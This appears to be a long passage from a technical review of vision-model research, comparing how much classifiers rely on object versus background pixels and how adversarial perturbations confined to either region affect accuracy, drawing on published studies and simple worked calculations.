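| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |

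The choice of background made almost no difference for the network trained on random backgrounds. The network trained on Mixed-Next learned to associate each background with the class before it on the list, because its training images always paired a class with the background of the next class. It did best on test images that followed the same pattern, and it scored below chance on backgrounds alone.

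Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of this loss seems to come from training on edited images, because a network trained on Mixed-Same, which is also edited but has backgrounds the network could still learn from, reached only 75.0%. Breaking the link between object and background seems to account for only about two points.

### Silhouettes, boxes and rough edges

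The silhouette of a blacked-out object can reveal its class. The nine-class ResNet-50 classified 55.8% of images correctly when the object's exact shape was black, but only 34.0% when the whole bounding box was black. The difference is almost 22 percentage points, although the text of *Noise or Signal* reports about 13. Part of the difference comes from nearby background, such as the branch under a bird, which is also hidden when the whole box is black.

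As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the size and proportions of a black box can reveal the class. To estimate this effect, the researchers tested a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds. Although it had learned nothing about scenery, it correctly classified 23.6% of the images with black boxes and 22.6% of those with filled boxes. If the nine-class ResNet-50 used the boxes equally well, they would explain about a third of its above-chance accuracy on backgrounds alone.

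GrabCut can also leave a thin border of the original background around an object, which stays with it in every mixed version. This border may help the network on Mixed-Rand, where the rest of the background is useless, so the background gap could be slightly too small. The rough edges of pasted objects make both mixed versions harder, so their effect largely cancels out in the gap.

### Noise on the object or on the background

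In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) left each object in its own photograph and added random noise to one region at a time, instead of using cut-outs. They built RIVAL10, a set of 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as birds, ships and trucks. Paid workers outlined the objects and the areas showing particular attributes, such as beaks and wheels.

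Let m be a mask with ones on the object, and let n be random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The two altered images are

noise on the object: x + n ⊙ m

noise on the background: x + n ⊙ (1 − m)

The results are then clipped to valid pixel values. Moayeri and colleagues used seven noise levels, from σ = 30 to σ = 210 on a 0 to 255 scale, and repeated each test ten times per image. With about 5,000 test images, this came to roughly 350,000 trials per model.

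Some models tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls, so the raw difference in accuracy isn't a fair comparison. The study therefore uses relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_obj is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. Suppose accuracy is 0.6 with noise on the object and 0.8 with noise on the background. The average is 0.7, and

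RFS = (0.8 − 0.6) / (2 · 0.3) = 0.33

The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so if the average is 0.7, the accuracies for the two regions can differ by at most 0.6 (1.0 and 0.4). RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

Normalisation also makes small differences increase RFS more when accuracy is near 0 or 1. Accuracies of 0.90 and 0.98 differ by only 0.08 but give an RFS of 0.67, twice as high as in the first example. RFS is therefore useful for comparing models with different tolerance to noise, but it does not show how many predictions the noise changed.

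### Which models and classes depend more on the background

On average, noise on the object harmed the models in Moayeri and colleagues' study more than noise on the background. Region size does not seem to explain this. If an object covers a quarter of an image, equally strong noise on every pixel puts three times as much squared noise in the background as in the object. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the same L2 norm in both regions, which in this example makes the noise on each object pixel about 1.7 times as strong as on each background pixel. The results were nearly the same, although the differences between classes shrank slightly.

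For many photographs of ships and birds, however, the models were more sensitive to noise on the background than on the object. (One sentence in the paper names cats instead of birds.) Attribution maps sometimes highlighted water or coastlines in images of ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders in images of birds. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, depended strongly on the object in every class. DeiT, a family of transformers trained on ordinary ImageNet with heavy data augmentation, depended on it much less.

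The RFS of ResNets also depended on how they were trained. The lowest values came from adversarially trained ResNets, which learn from images that PGD has altered to cause errors. Moayeri and colleagues found this surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to attacks. Using stronger or weaker attacks in training had little effect on RFS. The next-lowest values came from SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching different views of the same photograph.

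These differences were barely visible in Grad-CAM maps, which overlapped with the objects about equally well for most models, so the foreground focus discussed earlier cannot replace tests that change the image. RFS also rose with noise strength for transformers but stayed fairly stable for ResNets, so their ranking could depend on the noise level.

Another test replaced the whole background with grey. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, while transformers did well. Covering a single attribute, such as the ears or wheels, usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the largest average loss was about 3.5 points. A small loss does not mean that the covered part is unimportant, as the two-patch example showed.

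RIVAL10 has only ten fairly distinct classes, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks might give different results. They also trained a new final layer for each model, keeping the other layers fixed, and some of the test photographs had been in the models' original training data. Both of these make high accuracy easier to reach, and every model exceeded 90% on unaltered photographs.

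### Object focus in 326 models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the ImageNet-9 test to 326 existing models and converted the background gap into a score called object focus:

object focus = 1 − (accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand)

ResNet-50 had an object focus of 0.93, which corresponds to a gap of seven points, close to the six points in *Noise or Signal*. Among the five models that did best across all the study's measures, the transformer EVA02-B/14 had the highest object focus, at 0.97. ConvNeXtV2-B, a modern CNN, reached 0.96.

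The study also compared matched groups of models:

| Comparison | Average object focus |
|---|---|
| CNNs → transformers | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| CNNs trained on ImageNet → on ImageNet-21k | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| Standard training → adversarial training | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| Standard training → self-supervised, with all layers then trained on labels | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| Standard training → self-supervised, with only the last layer trained on labels | 0.93 → 0.88 |
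| Standard models → vision-language models | 0.93 → 0.93 |

Self-supervised models learn from images without class labels. Training all their layers on labels afterwards raised object focus, while training only the last layer lowered it. The difference between CNNs and transformers was statistically significant but only one point, so choosing a transformer over a recent CNN makes little difference to object focus on average.

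Object focus measures how much accuracy a model loses when the background's class changes. It does not measure the share of decisions based on the object, which is how Hesse and colleagues describe it. A value of 0.93 means that accuracy falls by seven points. A model that guesses at random would be right about 11% of the time on both versions, so it would have an object focus of 1 without using the object at all. The score is most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy on Mixed-Same.

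The two studies also differ on adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues found no significant change in object focus, whereas Moayeri and colleagues found a large fall in RFS on RIVAL10. Both can be right, because the tests alter the background in different ways. Hesse and colleagues replace one natural scene with another, which may support the wrong class. Moayeri and colleagues add noise, which disrupts the background without adding evidence for any particular class. The noise also affects features at the object's edge, whose receptive fields include background pixels. An adversarially trained ResNet might be unusually sensitive to this disruption without relying more on what the scene depicts, but neither study tests this explanation.

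### Hiding the background before classification

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hiding misleading backgrounds helps CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by finding the best-matching text. A segmentation program divided each photograph into separate objects. For each object, the researchers covered everything else with grey, enlarged the object and gave the result to CLIP. They then had to choose which object's label to use.

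On Mixed-Rand, hiding the background raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.2% when the method kept the object for which CLIP gave the true label the highest probability. This choice requires knowing the correct answer. The practical version instead kept the object about which a group of CLIP models was most certain, and its accuracy was 88.6%, lower than on whole images. Hiding the background therefore helps only if the program finds the right object.

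Enlarging the object may also account for part of the improvement. In another test, Rubinstein and colleagues left the background in place and gave the mask to AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 93.1% with the true label and to 91.2% without it. The gain without the true label is small, but it shows that marking an object can help even when the background is visible.

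Masks were more useful on ImageNet-D, a benchmark that includes objects in misleading settings. Masking raised CLIP's accuracy there from 17.6% to 60.4% without using the true label. The effect of the background thus varies greatly between test sets. ImageNet-9 pairs objects with random backgrounds, many of which may be harmless.

Rubinstein and colleagues also examined CounterAnimals, which contains natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower in uncommon settings. With the backgrounds covered in grey, the difference was still 8.5 points, even though the method used the true label to choose the animal. So more than half of the original difference must come from something other than the visible background. The animals in uncommon settings may be smaller, blurrier or in less typical poses. The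 same problem affects Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs.

### When the training photographs favour the background

Waterbirds is a dataset designed to make the background a tempting shortcut. It contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land, and most of the training images have the expected combination:

| Bird | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
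| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on these images. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations, was 74.9% with standard training. It fell to 33.4% when they removed the 240 images with unexpected combinations from the training set.

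Random guessing between waterbirds and landbirds would be right half the time. The 33.4% is presumably the accuracy on a group in which the bird and the background disagree, since the training set had no such images. If so, the network predicted the label that matched the background about two-thirds of the time. Object pixels therefore don't dominate in every CNN. When the bird and the background predict the training labels equally well, the labels don't determine which one the network uses.

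Roder and Schweighofer break this link by swapping the backgrounds automatically:

1. They mark patches as bird or background in 287 training images and use these to train a small detector.
2. The detector separates the birds from the backgrounds in all the other training images.
3. An inpainting program fills the holes in the backgrounds.
4. During training, the program repeatedly pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

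Without the unexpected combinations, this raised worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to about 92%. The swapping must account for much of the gain, but the program also resized, moved and rotated the birds, which may have helped. A strong set of standard augmentations without swapping lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%, so more variety alone was not enough.

The quality of the inpainting seems to matter little; Roder and Schweighofer report that even scrambled pixels worked well. A badly filled hole can reveal the shape of the removed bird, but the new bird comes from a random image, so the old silhouette does not predict its label. In a test of backgrounds alone, the silhouette could reveal the label, because it belongs to the object that the network has to identify.

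Large models can also rely on the background without any training on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% for CLIP and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model they instructed to ignore the background. Rubinstein and colleagues report 83.6% for a CLIP model on the same benchmark. The model versions and text prompts may explain part of the difference between the two CLIP results, but it is too large to treat either number as representative of CLIP in general.

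### Classifiers that reconstruct the image

Diffusion classifiers use an image generator to choose a label. The generator learns to remove noise from a picture with the help of a caption. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to a compressed version of it and asks the generator to predict that noise under each possible caption. It then picks the caption with the smallest error:

error(c) = average of w_t · ‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

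Here c is the caption, z_t is the compressed image with an amount of noise set by t, ε is the actual noise, ε̂ is the generator's prediction of ε, and w_t is a weight. The average runs over noise levels and random draws.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Both use the same text encoder, so the comparison mainly concerns how they match images with text. The test images come from 20 classes of ImageNet-B, which keeps the object and changes its background. Some new backgrounds fit the object, while others have conflicting colours or textures. The paper also tests the object with no background.

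Fathi and colleagues report that the diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the background changed, and conclude that it relies heavily on the background. Its error formula suggests one reason. Unlike CLIP, which can recognise an object without reconstructing the background, the diffusion classifier adds up errors over the whole image, so a background that covers three-quarters of the image supplies three-quarters of the terms. Terms that are the same for every caption cancel out in the comparison, but if the caption "ship" makes the generator better at predicting noise over water, a large area of sea can affect the total more than a small object does.

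## Whether object pixels are the most vulnerable to adversarial changes

A classifier that relies mainly on the object may still be easy to fool through the background. Researchers have compared the two regions by splitting a finished adversarial perturbation into object and background parts, and by attacking each region separately. Changes to the object were more effective in most comparisons, but attacks that left the object untouched often succeeded too. The attacks date from 2015 to 2021, and most of the targets were CNNs that are now old.

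### A finished attack cut in two

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), a different group from the one that studied effective receptive fields, attacked AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. For each image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would push the right label out of the top five.

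They did this in two ways. The first, which they call BFGS after its optimisation algorithm, minimises

η · ‖δ‖₁ + loss(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the changes, and η is a small weight. The loss is the score of the correct class until that class leaves the top five, and zero afterwards. The second method, Sign, is FGSM with the smallest step that causes an error. In the paper's examples, BFGS concentrated its changes on the object, while Sign spread them evenly. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) notes that most attacks search the whole image regardless of where the object is, particularly when the budget hardly limits how many pixels can change.

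Luo and colleagues then masked each finished perturbation to keep only the part inside the human-drawn box or only the part outside it. The object part alone lowered AlexNet's accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with the background part alone than with the object part alone. The gap was clear even for perturbations too faint to see, and the pattern was the same for the other networks and the Sign attack.

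This experiment shows which part of an existing perturbation caused the damage, but not how much damage a perturbation designed for the background could cause. Suppose each unit of change lowers the score by 1 at an object pixel and by 0.9 at a background pixel. An attack that minimises the total change will alter only the object pixel, so its background part will have no effect. However, an attack on the background pixel would need only 11% more change to lower the score by the same amount.

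Sign is less prone to this problem. If the loss behaves like a weighted sum, the best direction for each pixel doesn't depend on the others, so the background part of a Sign attack is already the best background attack of that strength. In a real network, the best direction for a pixel may depend on the rest of the image. For example, without the object part of the attack, a different wrong class might be easier to reach, and a new attack could target that class. Luo and colleagues recognise that effective perturbations away from the object might exist, and write that this "needs to be verified".

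### The local linearity hypothesis

Luo and colleagues wanted to explain why the effective part of the perturbation lay on the object. An earlier theory held that CNNs are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, in which many tiny changes add up. If a class score S were linear everywhere, then

S(x + δ) = S(x) + S(δ)

The measured scores did not fit this equation. Close to the original image, however, the score changed almost in proportion to the strength of the perturbation. Luo and colleagues drew a straight line between the scores at x and x + 2δ and measured how much the real score differed from it. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than when assuming the network is linear everywhere. The line meets the real score at both ends by construction, so the test measures only how much the score curves in between.

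They conclude that a CNN responds linearly to small changes in regions containing an object it recognises, and may respond non-linearly elsewhere. They attribute this to the ReLUs. If more ReLUs are active over a recognised object, small changes there should add up more reliably.

The linearity test perturbs the whole image, so it does not compare the object with the background. Linearity alone would not make a region vulnerable either. While no ReLU gate switches, the score responds linearly to background pixels too, but a region is vulnerable only if its pixels have large weights in the score. Kim and colleagues also had the impression that filters pass object and background features about equally often, which gives the ReLU explanation little support.

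### Cropping as a defence

Luo and colleagues also tested a defence they call foveation, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. It crops the attacked image to one region, enlarges the crop to the network's input size and classifies that instead. The table shows top-five accuracy in per cent, with crops that follow the human-drawn box:

| Network | Unaltered image | BFGS attack | BFGS attack, then crop | Sign attack | Sign attack, then crop |
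|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 72.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4 | 1.0 | 83.1 | 0.1 | 72.9 |
| VGG | 85.4 | 0.6 | 82.6 | 0.1 | 68.6 |

A defender would not normally have a human-drawn box. When a program chose three eye-catching regions instead, AlexNet's accuracy after the BFGS attack was 70.8%.

Cropping works even though it keeps the perturbation on the object, which was found to do most of the damage. Luo and colleagues propose that it works because it also enlarges and moves the object. CNNs learn to recognise objects at many sizes and positions, but on their account perturbations stop working when they are moved or resized. To test this, they attacked the cropped object alone, so that there was no background perturbation to remove, and put the attacked crop back into its photograph. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 1.8% to 75.1%.

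These perturbations were only just strong enough to cause an error, so even a slight disturbance could undo them. Cropping raised AlexNet's accuracy from 11.7% to only 54.0% against a BFGS attack with a fixed strength of 5.3 per pixel. That strength is about a third of the level at which Luo and colleagues judged BFGS perturbations to become visible. An adversary who knows which crop the defender uses can also compute an attack for that crop. Luo and colleagues suggest switching to a different crop, but they did not test attacks designed to survive many crops at once.

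### Separate searches for the object and the background

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, avoided the main weakness of the cutting experiment by searching for a new attack in each region. Their black-box attack used only the network's confidence and could change one, three or five pixels by any amount. They tested three CNNs on CIFAR-10, with 500 random test images for each, and used GrabCut to separate objects from backgrounds.

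They used differential evolution, a search method that gradually improves a set of candidate attacks. For one pixel, it works as follows:

1. Create 400 candidates, each with a position and a colour.
2. For each candidate, combine three others into a new one, v = c₁ + F · (c₂ − c₃), where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
3. Mix the values of v with those of the old candidate, and keep the mixture if it lowers the network's confidence in the original label further.
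4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or stop when the label changes.

To restrict the search to one region, Wang and colleagues ignored any change outside it. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent:

| Network | Pixels changed | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 1 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| AllConv | 3 | 47.0 | 40.2 | 19.4 |
| AllConv | 5 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
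| NiN | 1 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| NiN | 3 | 67.8 | 59.8 | 35.6 |
| NiN | 5 | 75.4 | 60.0 | 35.2 |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 51.4 |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 48.2 |

When an adversary could change only one pixel, limiting the choice to object pixels worked almost as well as allowing any pixel in the image. Limiting the choice to background pixels cut the success rate by more than half. The object was also more vulnerable than the background in all the other rows of the table.

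### Images that are vulnerable in both regions

The one-pixel results also give an estimate of how many images are vulnerable in both regions. If the searches found every vulnerable image, the success rate for the whole image would be the share of images vulnerable in at least one region. For VGG-16, the share vulnerable in both would then be

41.6 + 18.2 − 43.4 = 16.4%

The same calculation for the other networks gives the following percentages:

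| Network | Vulnerable only in the object | Vulnerable in both | Vulnerable only in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 6.6 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| NiN | 11.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| VGG-16 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 1.8 |

Around 90% of the VGG-16 images with a vulnerable background pixel also had a vulnerable object pixel. If vulnerability in the two regions were independent, only 7.6% of images would be vulnerable in both. Some images seem to be vulnerable everywhere, presumably because the network was already close to assigning another label.

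These estimates depend on how thorough the searches were. Wang and colleagues also ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every wrong label, and counted the image as vulnerable if any worked. For one-pixel attacks on VGG-16, this raised the success rates only slightly, to 44.6% for the whole image, 42.8% for the object and 20.2% for the background. These rates give an overlap of 18.4%, so the original estimate seems reasonable.

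The searches with more pixels were much less thorough. For VGG-16, the background success rate fell from 51.4% with three pixels to 48.2% with five. A complete search could not produce this drop, because an attack that may change five pixels can leave two of them unchanged. With nine targeted attacks per image, the five-pixel rate for the background rose to 66.8%. Restricting the attack to one region may have made the search harder, since some of the five changes could fall outside it and have no effect.

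### The size of each region

Wang and colleagues do not report or correct for the areas of their objects and backgrounds. A larger region offers more pixels to choose from, so it could be more vulnerable even if its individual pixels were not.

A simple model shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose every pixel has the same small chance p of being vulnerable, independently of the others. The probability that a region of n pixels contains at least one vulnerable pixel is

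1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To match the one-pixel results for VGG-16, the ratio of object pixels to background pixels would have to be

ln(1 − 0.416) / ln(1 − 0.182) ≈ 2.7

For area alone to explain the gap, the object would have to fill about 73% of the image, or about two-thirds for AllConv and NiN. The true requirement is probably higher, because some images are more fragile than others, and a larger region then helps less than estimated. But many CIFAR-10 objects do fill much of the frame, so without measurements of their size, area could still explain a good part of the gap.

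Area is a less likely explanation for the results on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues attacked one pixel in each of 420 test images. They marked the objects with U²-Net, a program for salient object detection, which finds the region that draws a viewer's eye and may therefore miss the labelled object. They then checked the masks by hand. Converted from percentages, the numbers of successful attacks were:

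| Network | Anywhere | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47 | 45 | 29 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 | 13 | 4 |

If the marked regions covered about 35.8% of the image, the ImageNet average from Russakovsky and colleagues, the backgrounds had nearly twice as many pixels as the objects but produced fewer successful attacks. Relative to its area, the object would have been about three to six times as vulnerable as the background. The estimate is rough because the ResNet-50 comparison is based on 13 successful attacks on the object and four on the background.

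The search was also far from complete. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and 100 rounds with 400 candidates test only about 40,000 changes. The successful attacks on ResNet-50 that could change object pixels all came in the first round, so evolution had hardly improved on the initial random candidates. A more thorough search would probably find more vulnerable images, and the ratio between the regions might change.

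### Altered pixels on a cloud service

A test of a commercial classifier gave a mixed result. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, used a segmentation program to find the animal in each of 100 ImageNet photographs. They altered pixels on the animal, outside it, or at random across the whole image, and sent the altered images to the animal classifier of the Chinese company Baidu. They compared the three placements at equal numbers of altered pixels, increasing that number from test to test.

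When Li and colleagues turned pixels white, changes to the animal caused many errors. When they only doubled the pixels' brightness, changing random pixels caused more errors than changing pixels on the animal. They suspected that brighter background pixels looked more like the animal. To check this, they gave background pixels the animal's average colour, which caused more errors than doubling their brightness.

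This check is inconclusive, because changing a pixel to the animal's average colour may alter it much more than doubling its brightness does. Another result also counts against the explanation: Baidu's classifier made no errors when they doubled the brightness of every pixel outside the animal. Scattered bright pixels may do more harm because they create specks with sharp edges, while brightening the whole background leaves its pattern largely intact.

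Doubling also changes some pixels more than others. A black pixel stays black, and a value of 200 can rise only to 255. Pixels on a black dog would therefore change much less than pixels on a lawn. The random pixels also came from the whole image, including the animal, so this was not a direct comparison of object and background.

This test also did not optimise the changes, as BFGS or differential evolution would. It measures how well a classifier tolerates crude damage to scattered pixels, much like the noise tests on RIVAL10. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on cloud services that detect pornographic images and found that altering pixels on the people shown was much more effective than altering random pixels. With 2,000 pixels altered, about 4% of the image, 91% of the pictures got past Microsoft's Azure detector.

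### Attacks confined to the background

Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, designed an attack that changes only background pixels. They used a program to draw a box around the object in each of nine photographs, then ran PGD with a perturbation budget of zero inside the box. Inception v3's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was not among its top ten predictions for any attacked image.

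The network had already mistaken one of the nine, a kite, for an umbrella, so the attack changed eight correct answers. It altered 49% of the pixels on average, though 15.5% were enough for a photograph of a hammer. Because the boxes were imperfect, a few of the altered pixels may have been on the objects. Rothberg and colleagues did not run a matching attack on the objects alone, so this experiment shows that a background attack can succeed, but not whether it is easier than an object attack.

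They also trained small CNNs on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Here the background attack spared the middle pixels of each image, and they did not trace each object. It lowered accuracy from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST. The changes were probably easy to see, because each pixel could change by up to 0.3, which would be about 77 levels out of 255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

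The study also reports the loss, which allows a comparison with attacks on the whole image:

| Training images | CIFAR-10, whole-image attack | CIFAR-10, background attack | MNIST, whole-image attack | MNIST, background attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54.00 | 2.96 | 68.19 | 61.80 |
| Attacked backgrounds | 45.37 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Attacked whole images | 2.34 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

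On MNIST, the background attack was almost as damaging as the attack on the whole image. MNIST digits are light strokes on a plain black background, and grey marks around a digit can suggest a different one. On CIFAR-10, the attack was far more damaging when it could also change the middle of the image, where the object usually is. Training a CIFAR-10 network on attacked backgrounds almost eliminated the effect of background attacks, but lowered the loss under whole-image attacks by only 16%.

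### Visible patches in a corner

An adversary who doesn't need to hide the change can alter a much smaller area. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, with noise computed to raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the score of the original class. They placed the square near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the object. The attack made Inception v3 give a wrong label in 98% of the cases tested. However, the patches could have values outside the range of a real image, which Karmon and colleagues compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye.

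Each patch worked only at its exact position. Moving it by a single pixel restored the original label, as cropping did in the foveation experiments. Karmon and colleagues then computed new patches on 100 photographs at randomly changing positions. These patches worked on other photographs, and on average they removed the original label at 97% of the positions tested. A perturbation can therefore work despite being moved if the adversary plans for it, which weakens the case for cropping as a defence. The result may not apply to faint perturbations, because the strength of these patches was not limited.

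Patches restricted to valid pixel values were less successful. They were placed in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs, and removed the original label in 78.9% of attempts and produced the chosen label in 74.1%. Success also varied with the chosen class. A patch for "baseball" worked on most photographs, while one for "volcano" usually failed, perhaps because a volcano is harder to suggest with a small pattern.

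Karmon and colleagues did not report separate success rates for positions on and off the object. But the movable patches worked almost everywhere, so exact position seems to matter little for patches this strong. Like the change to the bare wall in the earlier example, they add strong evidence for a rival class without altering the evidence for the object.

The network's gradients did not reliably reveal the patch either. When Karmon and colleagues changed attacked images step by step to restore the original label, many of the changes fell outside the patch, and the patch sometimes hardly changed. A gradient-based attribution map could therefore miss the pixels that caused the error.

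### Attacks on cropped photographs

*Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) compared FGSM attacks on full photographs with attacks on photographs cropped to the object's bounding box. The test used 1,130 images from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual settings. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255, ResNet-152 classified 2.4% of the attacked full photographs correctly and 10.6% of the attacked crops. VGG-19 and Inception v3 were also more accurate on the attacked crops.

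Borji enlarged the crops to the same 224 by 224 pixels as the full photographs and let the adversary change every pixel in both, so the test doesn't show whether the background is more vulnerable than the object. The crops had a larger object and less clutter, and they were easier to classify even without an attack, by around 20 to 30 percentage points on ObjectNet. Their higher accuracy under attack may simply be due to this initial difference.

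Two other experiments in the same study come closer to comparing regions. In the first, Borji trained small CNNs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Removing the background part of each FGSM perturbation made the networks much more robust. In the second, a ResNet-18 learned to classify objects from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with their backgrounds blacked out. Removing the perturbation from the blacked-out area again raised accuracy under attack, so changes to an area with no content had contributed to the errors.

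These results differ from those of Luo and colleagues, who found that the object part did nearly as much damage as the whole perturbation. Area may explain some of the difference, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount and the objects covered only about 19% of the original COCO photographs. Borji did not test the background part alone, so the study doesn't show which part was more damaging. Borji also did not compute a new attack for the object after removing the background part, and such an attack would probably have been stronger.

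### Relative and absolute vulnerability

Even when the object is the more vulnerable region, the background can also be vulnerable. In the one-pixel tests on VGG-16, protecting the background from changes would have prevented hardly any errors, because nearly all the vulnerable images had a vulnerable pixel on the object. Protecting the object would have prevented more than half of the errors. But it would not have stopped the PGD attack on Inception v3's backgrounds or most of the patches in the corner.

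The evidence that object pixels are more vulnerable is strongest for attacks that change only a few pixels. It is less direct for attacks that change many pixels slightly, because Luo and colleagues only cut up existing perturbations and Rothberg and colleagues attacked only the whole image or the background. A direct test would run new PGD attacks with the same budget on object and background regions of equal area in the same photographs. The result could still depend on the kind of budget. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that an attack limited by a measure of visible difference put relatively more of its changes in the background than an L2 attack did, and Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, deliberately allowed larger changes in the background.

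Nobody appears to have repeated either main comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The newest network in the two studies is ResNet-50, from 2015, and neither study includes a vision transformer or an adversarially trained network. A 2026 study by Fathi and colleagues gives some reason to expect a different pattern in other kinds of model. The diffusion classifier they studied had higher reconstruction error on the background than on the object at every noise level, and backgrounds with conflicting colours or textures widened the gap. But those backgrounds were edited scenes, so the experiment does not show where a small perturbation computed against the classifier would do the most damage.

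## Where an adversary gains by concentrating perturbations

Object pixels are often the most vulnerable, but whether an adversary gains by changing only those pixels depends on the perturbation budget. Leaving the background alone weakens an attack that may change every pixel slightly, but an attack limited to a few pixels can often do just as well on the object alone.

### The effect of a perturbation inside a mask

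A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at value i. If the adversary may only change values inside a mask M, the largest possible rise is

L-infinity budget ε: ε · (sum of |gᵢ| inside M)

L2 budget ε: ε · √(sum of gᵢ² inside M)

L0 budget of k values, each changing by up to c: c · (sum of the k largest |gᵢ| inside M)

Under an L-infinity budget, the best attack is FGSM. Under an L2 budget, the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to the loss gradient at that pixel, so the pixels that most affect the loss change the most.

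Suppose a greyscale image has 100 pixels. The object covers 25 of them, each with a gradient of 3, and the background covers 75, each with a gradient of 1. With ε and c both set to 1, the largest rises in the loss are:

| Budget | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 150 | 75 (50%) | 75 (50%) |
| L2 | 17.3 | 15.0 (87%) | 8.7 (50%) |
| Ten pixels | 30 | 30 (100%) | 10 (33%) |

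Under the L-infinity budget, an adversary gains as much from attacking the background as from attacking the object, because the background's larger area makes up for its lower sensitivity. Under the L2 budget, an adversary who attacks only the object needs about 15% more budget to match the whole-image attack, while one who attacks only the background needs twice as much. An adversary who can change only ten pixels does just as well by attacking only the object as by attacking the whole image.

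Whether an adversary gains by concentrating perturbations on the object depends on where the loss has a gradient. In the earlier example of the bare wall, the loss had a gradient only in the background, so restricting FGSM to the object's pixels would have made it useless.

### What a mask can improve

Any perturbation that fits inside a mask is also available to an adversary without a mask, so at a fixed budget the best masked attack can't be stronger than the best unmasked one. This holds for real networks too, because it doesn't depend on the loss behaving like a weighted sum. If a masked attack does better in an experiment, the unmasked attack must have failed to find the strongest perturbation, perhaps because it ran out of time.

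A mask can still reduce the number of changed pixels or make the changes harder to see. In the 100-pixel image, an object-only attack with an L-infinity budget of 2 has the same effect as a whole-image attack with a budget of 1. The object-only attack changes 25 pixels instead of 100, and its changes add up to 50 instead of 100. But the L2 norm stays at 10 and the largest change doubles, so it isn't clear which attack a viewer would notice first.

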